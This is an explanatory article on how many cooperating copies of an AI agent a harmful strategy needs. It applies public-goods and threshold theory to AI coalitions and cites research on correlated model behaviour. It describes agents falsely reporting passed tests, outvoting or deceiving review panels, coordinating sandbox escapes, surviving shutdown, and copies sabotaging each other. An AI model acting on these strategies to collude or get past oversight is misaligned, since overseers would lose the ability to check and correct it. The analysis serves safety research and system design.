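# Critical numbers of cooperating AI agents: when deception or resistance needs many copies

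## Which harmful strategies need many agents

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to carry out tasks. Companies often run many agents at once, and many of these can be copies of one model. The copies may divide up a job, pass each other messages or check each other's work. Safety researchers therefore ask whether a group of agents could do harm that none of its members could do alone, and how many agents it would take.

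The number of agents needed depends on the kind of harm. A software agent told to fix a bug and run the tests could skip the tests and report that they all passed. One agent can do this alone, and the lie works if the person who reads the report doesn't check. Now suppose a company has nine agents review the records of a failed safety test, and accepts whatever verdict at least five of them return. If the others report honestly, it takes five dishonest reviewers to get the test accepted as a pass, because four or fewer would be outvoted.

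An *instance*, or copy, is one running session of a model. Copies share the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its responses, but each may have different instructions and a different record of events. A *coalition* is a set of agents that act together on a strategy their operators did not authorise. The *critical number* of a strategy is the size of the smallest coalition that has at least a 50% chance of succeeding with it. This number is one for the skipped tests and five for the safety verdict. *Resistance* means acting against correction, shutdown or oversight by the people responsible for the agent. A single agent can resist by deleting the script meant to stop it, and a coalition can resist by repeatedly restarting its members' sessions.

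AI agents can form a coalition without communicating. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "collusion" to mean unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and notes that a common cause, like communication, can align two systems' choices. This makes coalitions hard to foresee from tests on one agent. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts collusion among the dynamics that single-agent safety tests cannot predict. A tester who watched one reviewer at a time might well catch it lying, but would learn little about whether four more would lie on the same day.

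### Three thresholds

Two other quantities are easy to mistake for the critical number. One is the *critical fraction*, the smallest share of committed agents needed to convert the rest of a population. A committed agent keeps to one behaviour whatever the others do. The critical fraction matters for *contagion*, in which agents adopt a behaviour because they see others do it. The change can be sudden, and Hammond and colleagues discuss such jumps as phase transitions, in which a small change, such as the arrival of some new agents, abruptly shifts the behaviour of the whole system. The other quantity is the maximum group size, above which agents can no longer agree on a plan.

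The three can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A company runs 200 agents that can all talk to each other. Five dishonest reviewers can pass a false safety verdict. If a tenth of the agents insist on a false claim, the rest will repeat it. No group of more than 50 agents can agree on a plan. The company then imposes a *cap* of 100, which limits how many agents can run or communicate at one time.

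The cap doesn't change the vote, since five reviewers are still enough. It makes the population easier to sway, because a tenth of the agents is now ten instead of 20. The ceiling had already ruled out plans that need more than 50 agents to agree. The cap does stop a strategy that needs 150 agents but no agreement, such as flooding a server with requests. A *partition*, which divides agents into groups that cannot communicate or share resources, has a similar mixed effect. In a closed group of 50, five committed agents would make up the tenth.

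### How success depends on numbers

Economists and sociologists worked out most of the theory for human groups. They studied public goods, such as flood defences, which everyone in a group enjoys once they exist. For a coalition of agents, the public good is the success of its strategy.

Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what individuals contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only the smallest individual contribution. Under the best-shot rule, it gets the largest, as when many people look for one prize and any of them may find it. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to computer security and illustrated them with a city under attack. The city's safety may depend on the total work put into its wall,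 on the height of the wall at its lowest point, or, if there are several walls, on the height of the highest one.

*A Theory of the Critical Mass* (Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira, 1985) distinguishes efforts that depend on the sum of contributions by their *production function*, the curve that relates total contributions to the chance of obtaining the good. One of its examples is a pothole that residents want the city to fix.

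In the linear case, each telephone call adds 0.02 to the chance of a repair, so 25 calls give even odds and 50 make a repair certain. Oliver and colleagues think such cases are uncommon in collective action.

In a middle-class district the curve decelerates, rising steeply and then flattening. The first call brings the chance to 0.4, the second to 0.7 and the third to 0.8, and the next three add only 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The critical number is two, and a single caller already has a fair chance.

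In a poor district with little political influence, the curve accelerates. Twenty calls bring the chance to 0.01 and 40 calls to 0.1, but 60 calls worry city hall enough to make it 0.9, so the critical number is somewhere between 41 and 60. Removing a third of the callers, from 60 to 40, lowers the poor district's chance from 0.9 to 0.1. In the middle-class district, the same proportional cut, from six callers to four, lowers it only from 0.90 to 0.85. Limiting the number of agents is likewise far more effective against an accelerating strategy than against a decelerating one.

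The most extreme form of acceleration is a step. In the panel of nine reviewers, the chance is 0% with four dishonest votes and 100% with five. Many real curves are S-shaped, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat end, so a short stretch of one can look like any of these shapes.

A weakest-link strategy becomes less likely to succeed with each added member. Suppose each member of a coalition independently keeps to a false story under questioning with probability 0.95, and one slip exposes them all. With *n* members, the deception succeeds with probability 0.95 to the power *n*: 0.95 for one member, 0.60 for ten, and 0.36 for twenty. With fourteen or more members, exposure is more likely than success.

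A best-shot strategy has the opposite curve. If each agent has a 0.05 chance of getting past a security filter and one success is enough, the chance that at least one of *n* agents succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 0.05 for one agent, 0.40 for ten and 0.64 for twenty. The chance passes one half at the fourteenth agent, and each added agent raises it by less than the one before.

Some cases fall between the plain sum and the weakest link. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gave a formula for them that ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight, and adds them up. The result is the plain sum if every weight is one, and the weakest link if the smallest contribution has weight one and the others zero. Weights that decline gradually would suit a false story that stays believable after a vague answer or two but depends heavily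 on the agent that tells it worst.

More members can therefore help or hurt. Varian derived this for systems whose reliability depends on the effort of people who find effort easy or hard to different degrees. A larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it easy, which raises reliability under the total-effort rule, but also someone who finds it hard, which lowers reliability under the weakest-link rule. The effect of group size also depends on whose success is being counted. If the company required a unanimous verdict from its nine reviewers, all nine would have to agree to a false pass, but any one of them could block a true pass.

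The shape of the curve affects whether a coalition gets started. Oliver and colleagues compare the effort a contribution takes, *k*, with the value a person places on the good, *V*. Another contribution is worth making only if it raises the chance of success by more than *k*/*V*. If each resident values the repair at 50 times the effort of a call, *k*/*V* is 0.02. When residents decide in turn, the first five calls in the middle-class district are worth making and the sixth is not. In the poor district, the first 20 calls each add an average of only 0.0005 to the chance of success, so nobody calls, although calls 41 to 60 would each add 0.04.

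Oliver and Marwell (2001), in *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?*, complain that many who cite their work treat the critical mass as a threshold. That reading fits only the accelerating case, where the first contributors bear the burden of starting for the others. On a decelerating curve, the first contributors supply most of the good themselves and the rest can free ride. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that free riding among human subjects was least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule, as theory predicted. It is unclear whether copies of one model would weigh their contributions separately, as these people did.

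### Strategies sorted by shape

Cooperating agents can outvote a panel of checkers only once they reach a critical number, which the voting rule sets. Only agents with a vote count towards that number, so a thousand more copies elsewhere in the company make no difference unless they can join the panel or sway its members.

Keeping up a shared false account is a weakest-link strategy, because it fails if any agent that knows the truth tells it. The number of agents needed therefore depends on how many know the truth. If four agents saw a file disappear, all four have to tell the same lie. Adding a fifth agent that saw nothing brings no benefit and creates another chance of a slip. This is the only kind of strategy where a larger group helps the overseers. Records matter even more than group size. A log that the agents cannot alter contradicts the false account however many of them tell it,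 so no critical number exists.

When agents pool their labour, the number needed depends on the amount of work and the time available. If a hidden piece of software takes 40 agent-days to write and an audit is due in two days, the critical number is 20, assuming the work divides neatly. Without the audit, one copy could do the job in 40 days. The threshold therefore comes from the deadline, or from another limit on what a single agent can do over time, such as session length. Hammond and colleagues describe a related present-day case, which they call swarm attacks, using the example of a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines each send a modest amount of traffic to a site until it is overloaded. They don't say how many agents a swarm attack needs, which is reasonable because the number would depend on the target's capacity. In practice several strategies may run together,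 so in an incident such as the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the strategies have to be separated before one can say how much the number of agents contributed.

Hammond and colleagues distinguish this kind of accumulation from emergence, where a group does something that none of its parts does. For example, a termite colony builds a mound, though a single termite may be unable to. In early 2025, they knew of no example of such collective agency among advanced AI agents and called discussion of it speculative. Most of the strategies we can now quantify are accumulations.

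Agents can also pool information. The same survey describes attacks that piece together sensitive facts from several sources, each with limited access. If a password has five parts and five agents can each read a different one, the chance of success jumps when all five cooperate, while four agents may have nothing useful.

Gathering information by risky trials is closer to best-shot. Suppose 20 routes lead out of a sandbox (a sealed environment for testing agents), 19 of them have alarms, and the operators shut down any agent that sets one off. If each copy picks a route at random, 14 copies are needed for an even chance that at least one gets out. If the copies can agree beforehand who tries which route, ten are enough, so communication reduces the number needed by four. There is a critical number only because a failed trial ends the agent that made it, since an agent that survived its failures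 could try ten routes by itself.

A plan that must survive the shutdown of some coalition members is also more likely to succeed with many copies. Suppose each member has a 90% chance of being found and stopped before it acts. If one survivor can finish the plan, a coalition of seven has a slightly better than even chance of success. If the plan takes three survivors, the coalition needs 27 members to reach similar odds. These figures assume that the operators stop each copy separately. If a developer can end every session of a model with a single command, seven copies have no better chance than one.

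Several serious strategies have a critical number of one, and no threshold protects against them. They include:

- a false report about work that nobody checks
- the leak of a file that the agent has permission to read
- a deliberate flaw in code that goes into use without review
- switching off a monitor whose settings the agent controls
- a veto where the rules demand unanimity

Capping the number of agents can make harmful acts that need only one agent rarer, because fewer agents have the opportunity, but each remaining agent can do as much harm as before. Useful measures limit what an agent can do alone. If a second agent must approve every change to the code, the critical number rises from one to two, provided the first agent cannot fool the second and the two do not fail together.

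A high critical number does not always provide a safe margin either. Four dishonest reviewers out of nine cannot succeed, but a single agent in the sandbox escapes one time in twenty, even though the critical number there is 14. Over enough attempts an agent will escape, so it matters whether the chance of success with few agents is zero or just low.

### What more capable agents change

The critical number depends on the strategy and on the agents' level of ability. When agents pool their labour on a job that takes *W* units of work, and each does *w* units a day for *t* days, the critical number is *W*/(*wt*), rounded up. Doubling the agents' speed halves the number needed, and in the audit example a twentyfold gain in speed would reduce it from 20 to one.

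For best-shot strategies, the middle column of the table gives the critical number, which is the smallest *n* for which 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ reaches one half, where *q* is the chance that one agent succeeds. For weakest-link strategies, the last column gives the largest coalition whose false story has at least an even chance of surviving when each member slips with the probability in the left column.

| Probability for each agent | Best shot: copies needed if each succeeds with this probability | Weakest link: largest coalition if each slips with this probability |
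|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 68 |
| 5% | 14 | 13 |
| 10% | 7 | 6 |
| 20% | 4 | 3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |

Greater ability reduces the number of copies that a best-shot strategy needs, and the early gains are large. Raising each copy's chance of success from 1% to 5% cuts the number needed from 69 to 14. Greater ability also lets a weakest-link strategy include more agents, so a story that only 13 agents could keep may become safe with 68. Both columns of the table assume that the agents succeed or fail independently. *Correlation*, the degree to which agents make the same choice because they share weights, training or inputs, breaks that assumption. If every copy in the sandbox picks the same wrong route, 14 copies do no better than one. A coalition can also be much larger than the table allows if every copy keeps to the same story for the same reason.

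Votes are different, since a more capable agent's vote counts no more than any other's. But an agent that can forge test records well enough to convince honest reviewers needs no accomplices on the panel, so the critical number for a false verdict falls from five to one. This is probably the most worrying change, because the voting rule would look as strong as before.

Some thresholds depend more on the mix of agents than on their number. Hammond and colleagues describe 2024 work by Jones and colleagues in which a person split tasks between two models, a highly capable one that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one with fewer restraints. When the task was to produce code with security holes, single models succeeded less than 3% of the time. Claude 3 Opus together with a version of Llama 2 70B whose safeguards had been bypassed succeeded 43% of the time. A person directed both models,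 so the pair was not strictly a coalition, but the same reasoning applies to coalitions. Two agents were enough because each had what the other lacked, and a second copy of either model would not have filled that gap. A single model with both the skill and the willingness would be enough on its own.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky gave an early estimate of how many copies might be available to meet these requirements. He assumed that the first human-level system would take about 10³⁰ computing operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computing power used for training could then run the system for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for a year each. He put that at 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. A developer might prefer fewer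 copies of a larger model or more copies of a smaller one, but he expected their total output to be at least as great. Hammond and colleagues also note that developers can spread the cost of training over millions of instances because software is easy to duplicate.

Karnofsky's argument depends on how the total number and resources of AI systems compare with those of humans. He assumes from the start that the systems coordinate, so he mostly leaves out what it would take for a large population of them to act as a coalition. His essay also describes a case in which the number of copies in use hardly matters. If people ran human-level AI on only a small part of the world's computers, a single system might still break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit human helpers, earn money and rent more machines. The whole plan could require an enormous number of copies even though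 one could begin it. A cap on the copies that a company runs would not limit those on servers outside its control.

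## Why copies of one model do not act independently

The table above assumes independent agents, but copies of one model may not be independent. They have the same weights and often the same tools and standing instructions. Their contexts can differ, including the task, the files each copy has read and any notes from earlier sessions. Even with identical contexts, two copies can produce different text, because the model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely words.

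Random sampling makes copies of a model act differently only when the model is undecided. If a model joins a coalition with probability 5% in some situation, about five of 100 copies will join. If the probability is 99%, nearly all of them will. An overseer who knows only that agents join 5% of the time on average can't tell whether every situation carries a 5% risk or whether one situation in 20 makes joining almost certain. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), separate samples of one model's answers to test questions are similarly correlated, because some questions are harder than others.

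### One hundred agents and a threshold of 20

Suppose a company runs 100 agents, each with a 5% chance of joining a coalition, and the coalition succeeds if at least 20 join. On average, five will. If the agents choose independently, the chance that exactly *k* join is C(100, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(100 − *k*), where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* agents out of 100. Adding this up from *k* = 20 to *k* = 100 gives the coalition about a one in 10 million chance of success. If the agents always choose alike, all 100 join 5% of the time, so the coalition succeeds nearly half a million times as often, even though each agent's chance of joining is still 5%.

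Perfect correlation is unrealistic, but a much weaker correlation can still make a coalition far more likely to succeed. Suppose the agents choose independently except in one run in 1,000, when something in a document they all read makes every copy join. The coalition now succeeds about once in 1,000 runs, almost always because of the shared document. Each agent's own chance of joining rises only from 5% to 5.1%. A tester who examined one agent at a time would need about 200,000 trials to detect the increase, and even then would not know that the extra cases all occurred in the same runs.

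Correlation makes both very large and very small coalitions more likely, so it can help or hinder a coalition. If each of the 100 agents had a 30% chance of joining, at least 20 would join about 99% of the time if they chose independently, but only 30% of the time if they all chose alike. Correlation adds risk when the critical number is well above the number of agents that usually join. People who design voting panels and approval rules try to create that gap, and a calculation that assumes independence will make their designs look much safer than they are.

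### The effective number of agents

Statisticians have a standard way to express how much correlation reduces the value of a large group. Let ρ be the correlation between two agents' choices, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. If each choice has variance *v* and every pair has correlation ρ, the average of *N* choices has variance *v*[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]/*N*. The average of *N*_eff independent choices would have variance *v*/*N*_eff. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent agents:

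*N*_eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

For 100 agents and ρ = 0.2, the effective number is 100/20.8, or about 4.8. Adding more agents barely raises it, because at a fixed ρ it cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is five here.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) points out that the formula treats every pair as equally correlated. This assumption would poorly fit a population with 50 copies each of two models. ρ can also change. In the paper's experiments, agreement between pairs rose from 0.51 to 0.78, where 1 is complete agreement, when copies of a small model discussed difficult arithmetic problems. Thirty copies that debated produced about as much variety as 1.8 independent answers, compared with about six when each copy only rechecked its own work.

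A more basic limitation is that the effective number measures how much an average varies, not the chance of crossing a threshold, so substituting 4.8 agents for 100 in the calculation above would be a mistake. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) shows this for majority votes, using agents that all copy a single choice with some fixed probability and otherwise choose independently. As the group grows, the effective number soon levels off, but the majority verdict keeps becoming more sensitive to the agents' leanings.

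The same problem appears with the 100 agents. In one pattern, occasional copying, all of them copy a single choice in a fifth of runs and choose independently in the rest. In another, occasional temptation, the agents face a situation in five of every 24 runs where each has a 24% chance of joining, and none join in the other 19. Both patterns have an average joining rate of 5%, a ρ of 0.2 and an effective number of 4.8.

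| How the 100 agents choose | Chance that at least 20 join | Chance that at least 50 join |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 10 million | effectively zero |
| Independently, with a shared trigger in 1 run in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Occasional copying (ρ = 0.2) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Occasional temptation (ρ = 0.2) | 18 in 100 | about 1 in 300 million |
| Always alike | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |

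Temptation is a greater danger than copying when the threshold is 20 agents, but copying is the greater danger when it is 50. Overseers would need to know how often large numbers of agents act alike, which takes much more data than estimating the correlation ρ from pairs of agents.

### Evidence from shared mistakes

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, the versions run in parallel, and the majority output is treated as correct. The full benefit depends on the versions failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether they do, using 27 programs written by students at two universities who were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar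 data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and had to pass 200 trial cases to enter the experiment.

In a million further tests, six of the programs never failed and the rest succeeded more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Four of the programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, an assumption that fails when a computer rounds its numbers.

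Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. In the original study, Knight and Leveson had warned that the result might not extend to other programs, and thought that voting could still be worthwhile with more versions. They suggested, as one possible explanation, that certain parts of any problem are harder, so different people make the same mistakes there. If so, agents that have little else in common can make the same errors because they share a task, and copies of one model are less independent to begin with than the students were.

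*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. Out of 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three.

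Each of those programs came from a different set-up. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) also examined groups of programs written by a single model. Across 224 problems and twelve models, voting among three or five programs achieved a little over 40% of the reliability gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. The figure was below 30% when one model had written all the programs in a group.

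*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlation between errors made by copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The copies bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.7, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The equivalent number of independent forecasters stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 as the group grew from five copies to 40.

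Begin and colleagues attribute much of this correlation between copies to preference optimisation, a training stage that steers a model towards answers people prefer. In one model family, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger. Several remedies reduced the correlation somewhat. Giving copies different roles, such as sceptic or statistician, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered it from 0.85 to 0.54, but higher temperatures made the answers noticeably worse. The questions were about popular misconceptions, which may have inflated all these figures, and none of the models was close to the frontier.

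Using different models instead of copies restores only some independence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) assembled a panel much like the nine reviewers of the safety test, with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Majority voting was 72% accurate, compared with the 94% expected from independent judges, and the best single model was practically as accurate as the majority vote.

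Questions that people found hard explained only a small part of that shortfall, which suggests that the models shared blind spots of their own. Eric Drexler, a researcher who writes about advanced AI, advises treating copies as one source, and Kohli's figures suggest that even a mixed panel deserves some of the same caution. Shared blind spots also use up the margin of safety in Byzantine bounds, the limits on how many faulty members a system of mutual checks can survive.

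More capable models may act even less independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

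The studies differ on how much sharing a developer matters. Kim and colleagues found slightly more agreement on errors between models from the same company. In the simulated markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), sharing a developer did not predict which models failed together, and capable models from different companies were more correlated than weak models from the same company. Begin and colleagues clearly benefited from mixing small models, whose errors correlated at 0.40 across families and 0.68 within them. A mixture of models is probably still safer than copies of one, but the advantage could shrink as models improve.

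Most of this evidence concerns honest mistakes on questions with a right answer, which differ from decisions to join a coalition. Begin and colleagues also told some copies to bet against the truth, and the correlation among those copies was 0.34, about half the figure for honest copies. Correlations measured on ordinary work may therefore be a poor guide to correlations in misbehaviour, and could be too high or too low.

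### Evidence from shared choices

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes copies of one model making similar choices where there was no right answer. In one experiment, agents built a computer game together. In an early version, 30 agents based on the same model came online at the same time, and 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In other runs, agents that could write short stories about anything chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group had to make something impressive, over half its members built one of two kinds of program.

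None of this requires any link between the copies while they run. If the model picks a certain branch name 60% of the time in a certain situation, about 18 of 30 separate copies will pick it, which is more than enough for a strategy that needs ten agents to choose the same name.

Anthropic also reports a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting although all do better if everyone cooperates. The agents settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their scores. They could talk to each other, so shared weights may not fully explain this. In another experiment, agents competed for a computer system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded the system with automatic requests, and in one run it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. The agents had all found the same selfish solution without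 agreeing to overload the system, and their combined requests exceeded its capacity.

Anthropic gives these results as examples and doesn't estimate how common such uniformity is. It expects agents in real use to vary more, because their histories will differ and they will not all be based on its model Claude. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation.

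### Reasoning about one's own copies

A copy might also consider that it has copies. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets two points if both cooperate and one point if both defect, while a lone defector gets three and its partner none. Defecting gains an agent one extra point whatever its partner does. *Causal decision theory* therefore recommends defecting, since neither agent's choice can cause the other's. Under *evidential decision theory*, what a choice indicates also matters. If the partner is an exact copy in the same position, choosing to cooperate is strong evidence that the partner will cooperate too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) argues that this makes cooperation rational, because mutual cooperation gives each agent more points than mutual defection. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called such reasoning superrationality.

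One of the 100 agents above could apply this reasoning when deciding whether to join a coalition. If the agent takes the others' choices as given and expects five of them to join, joining would achieve nothing. If it treats its choice as settling what all the copies choose, it compares a coalition of 100 with no coalition. It could reach that view without exchanging any messages. The same reasoning can favour refusal, since 100 copies could do far more damage than one and would be easier to notice.

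Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether language models reason like this. They told nine models how similar a partner's decision-making was to their own, as a percentage, then had them play the prisoner's dilemma for points. Six of the models always defected at 0% similarity, always cooperated at 100%, and switched fully to cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

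The other three did not follow this pattern. GPT 5.4 mini defected throughout, typically treating its partner as a separate decision-maker. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity and not at all at 100%. GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, chose roughly at random. Kundu and colleagues also cite an Anthropic evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory.

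A simple model accounts for much of the switching. Suppose both players plan to cooperate and one considers defecting. It believes its partner would defect too with probability *b* and would otherwise cooperate. Defecting then earns one point with probability *b* and three points otherwise, an average of 3 − 2*b*. This is less than the two points from cooperation whenever *b* is above one half.

The main objection is that real agents are seldom exact copies. Kundu and colleagues note that exact copies would need the same underlying model at the same numerical precision, the same surrounding software and the same prompts. Small differences also matter more in larger groups. If each of 99 other agents independently matches a copy's choice with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them do is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%. In the experiments, the models were much worse at cooperating on the basis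 of similarity when they had more than one partner.

This objection is strong against a plan that requires every copy to take part, such as telling a shared false story, but weaker against a plan that requires only a minimum number. If a plan requires 20 of 100 agents, an agent that chooses to act needs only 19 of the other 99 to make the same choice. At least that many almost certainly would, even if each had only a one-half probability of doing so.

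Differences in context matter more when they change what the agents are trying to do. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of the same model shared a machine, each with instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. With every model Anthropic tested, the copies began to sabotage each other, for example by disabling accounts and shutting down rival processes. Runs with Mythos 5 nearly always ended in a truce, but most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. Having the same weights did not give the copies the same goal, although they used similar methods.

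Agents can also overestimate how similar they are. When Kundu and colleagues had models rate their similarity to others based on written reasoning, the ratings were high even on a difficult exam where the models' answers often differed. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated based on similarity scores that supposedly came from random coin tosses and die rolls. A copy that trusted such a score could join a coalition expecting the others to join too, then find that hardly any had.

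## When joining others pays

Whether an agent benefits from joining a coalition depends on how many others join. If the coalition is too small to succeed, the agent is worse off than if it had stayed out, and if plenty of others have already joined, it may add nothing. Economists have studied this kind of decision in people since at least 1965, when Mancur Olson published *The Logic of Collective Action*.

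Olson argued, against a common assumption, that a group may fail to act even when its members would benefit, because each member can benefit without contributing. A household that pays nothing towards a flood wall stays as dry as its neighbours, and in a large town its payment would hardly change the wall. If every household reasons this way, the town has no wall. This is the free-rider problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. According to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, Olson's argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

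According to an entry in the Dictionary of Economics, Olson held that a group can act if it has few enough members or selective incentives, which reward or punish members individually according to whether they help. Otherwise, Olson wrote, "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". If that held for AI agents, running more copies would make a coalition less likely to form.

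### The deciding contributor

When success depends on a minimum number of contributors, one contribution can decide the outcome, like the fifth dishonest vote on the panel of nine reviewers. Palfrey and Rosenthal modelled this situation in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (1984). All *n* members decide at the same time whether to contribute, which costs each contributor *c*. If at least *k* members contribute, everyone receives a benefit worth 1, including those who gave nothing.

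A member's contribution makes a difference only if exactly *k* − 1 of the others contribute. With fewer, the effort fails anyway, and with more, it succeeds anyway. Contributing therefore pays when the probability of being the deciding contributor, multiplied by the benefit, exceeds the cost. If each of the others contributes with probability *p*, the condition is:

C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) × *p*^(*k* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) > *c*

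*Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) gives an example of a four-member group that needs two contributors, each of whom bears a cost of 0.2. A member's contribution is decisive if exactly one of the other three contributes. If each of them contributes with probability *p*, the chance of this is 3*p*(1 − *p*)². When *p* is 2%, the chance is about 0.06, which is too low to justify the cost. At 10% it is 0.24, so contributing is worthwhile. At 90% it falls to 0.03, and the member does better by not contributing, because the others will probably provide enough contributors.

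The group can settle only at an equilibrium, where no member would gain by changing its own choice. In one equilibrium, nobody contributes and the group fails. In another, each member contributes with probability 0.69, and the group succeeds 91% of the time. (A third, at 0.08, is unstable because a slight rise in contributions makes contributing more attractive.) The same four members, with the same costs and benefits, can reach either stable equilibrium, depending on what they expect of each other. If the cost were above 0.44, nobody would contribute, because no member could be decisive often enough to justify it.

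In this model, Olson was right that larger groups are less likely to succeed. Nöldeke and Peña prove that this holds for any fixed *k* above one, even in a group's best equilibrium, because each member of a larger group is less likely to be decisive. With six contributors needed and a cost of 0.2, the formula gives a 97% chance of success for a group of seven and 47% for a group of 22. With 23 members, the chance drops to zero.

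The proof assumes that all members contribute with the same probability. Palfrey and Rosenthal found another equilibrium, in which exactly the required number contribute and the rest do not, but the members then need a way to decide who contributes. Identical copies with no names or roles might have to all use the same probability, which is less reliable. Copies with numbered sessions could follow a rule such as "the six lowest numbers act", and the size of the group would no longer matter.

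Palfrey and Rosenthal also found that each equilibrium without refunds has a counterpart with refunds in which more members are expected to contribute. An agent has something like a refund if it can prepare a harmful action and quietly drop it when too few others join.

Keeping the required number secret is an unreliable defence. McBride (2003) added uncertainty about the threshold to the model and found that this reduces participation when the benefit is small but increases participation when the benefit is large enough. With a large enough benefit, members can no longer be confident that enough others have contributed, so each member's contribution is more likely to be decisive.

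### Joining after others have joined

In many real cases, people can watch what others do before they decide. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) uses a riot as an example. The more people riot, the smaller each rioter's chance of arrest, so a person who would never start a riot might join one. Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number of rioters they need to see before they join, which is the point where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

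Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, then the person with threshold 2 joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the window would still break, but nobody would be willing to be the second rioter, and the riot would end with one person. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the crowds differ only by 1 in one person's threshold.

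In general, the share of people rioting at the next moment equals the share whose thresholds are at or below the share rioting now. Granovetter applied this rule to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. No more than about six people riot when the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is below about 12.2, but nearly everyone riots when it is just above that value.

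Chance also affects whether a riot spreads. If crowds of 100 form at random from a city where thresholds from 0 to 99 are equally common, 37% of crowds contain nobody who will start a riot. Another 14% contain one starter but nobody who will join a lone rioter. Just over half of the crowds therefore end with at most one rioter, although everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city's mix exactly. For the same reason, a test in which one group of agents stays calm may be weak evidence about how the next group will behave.

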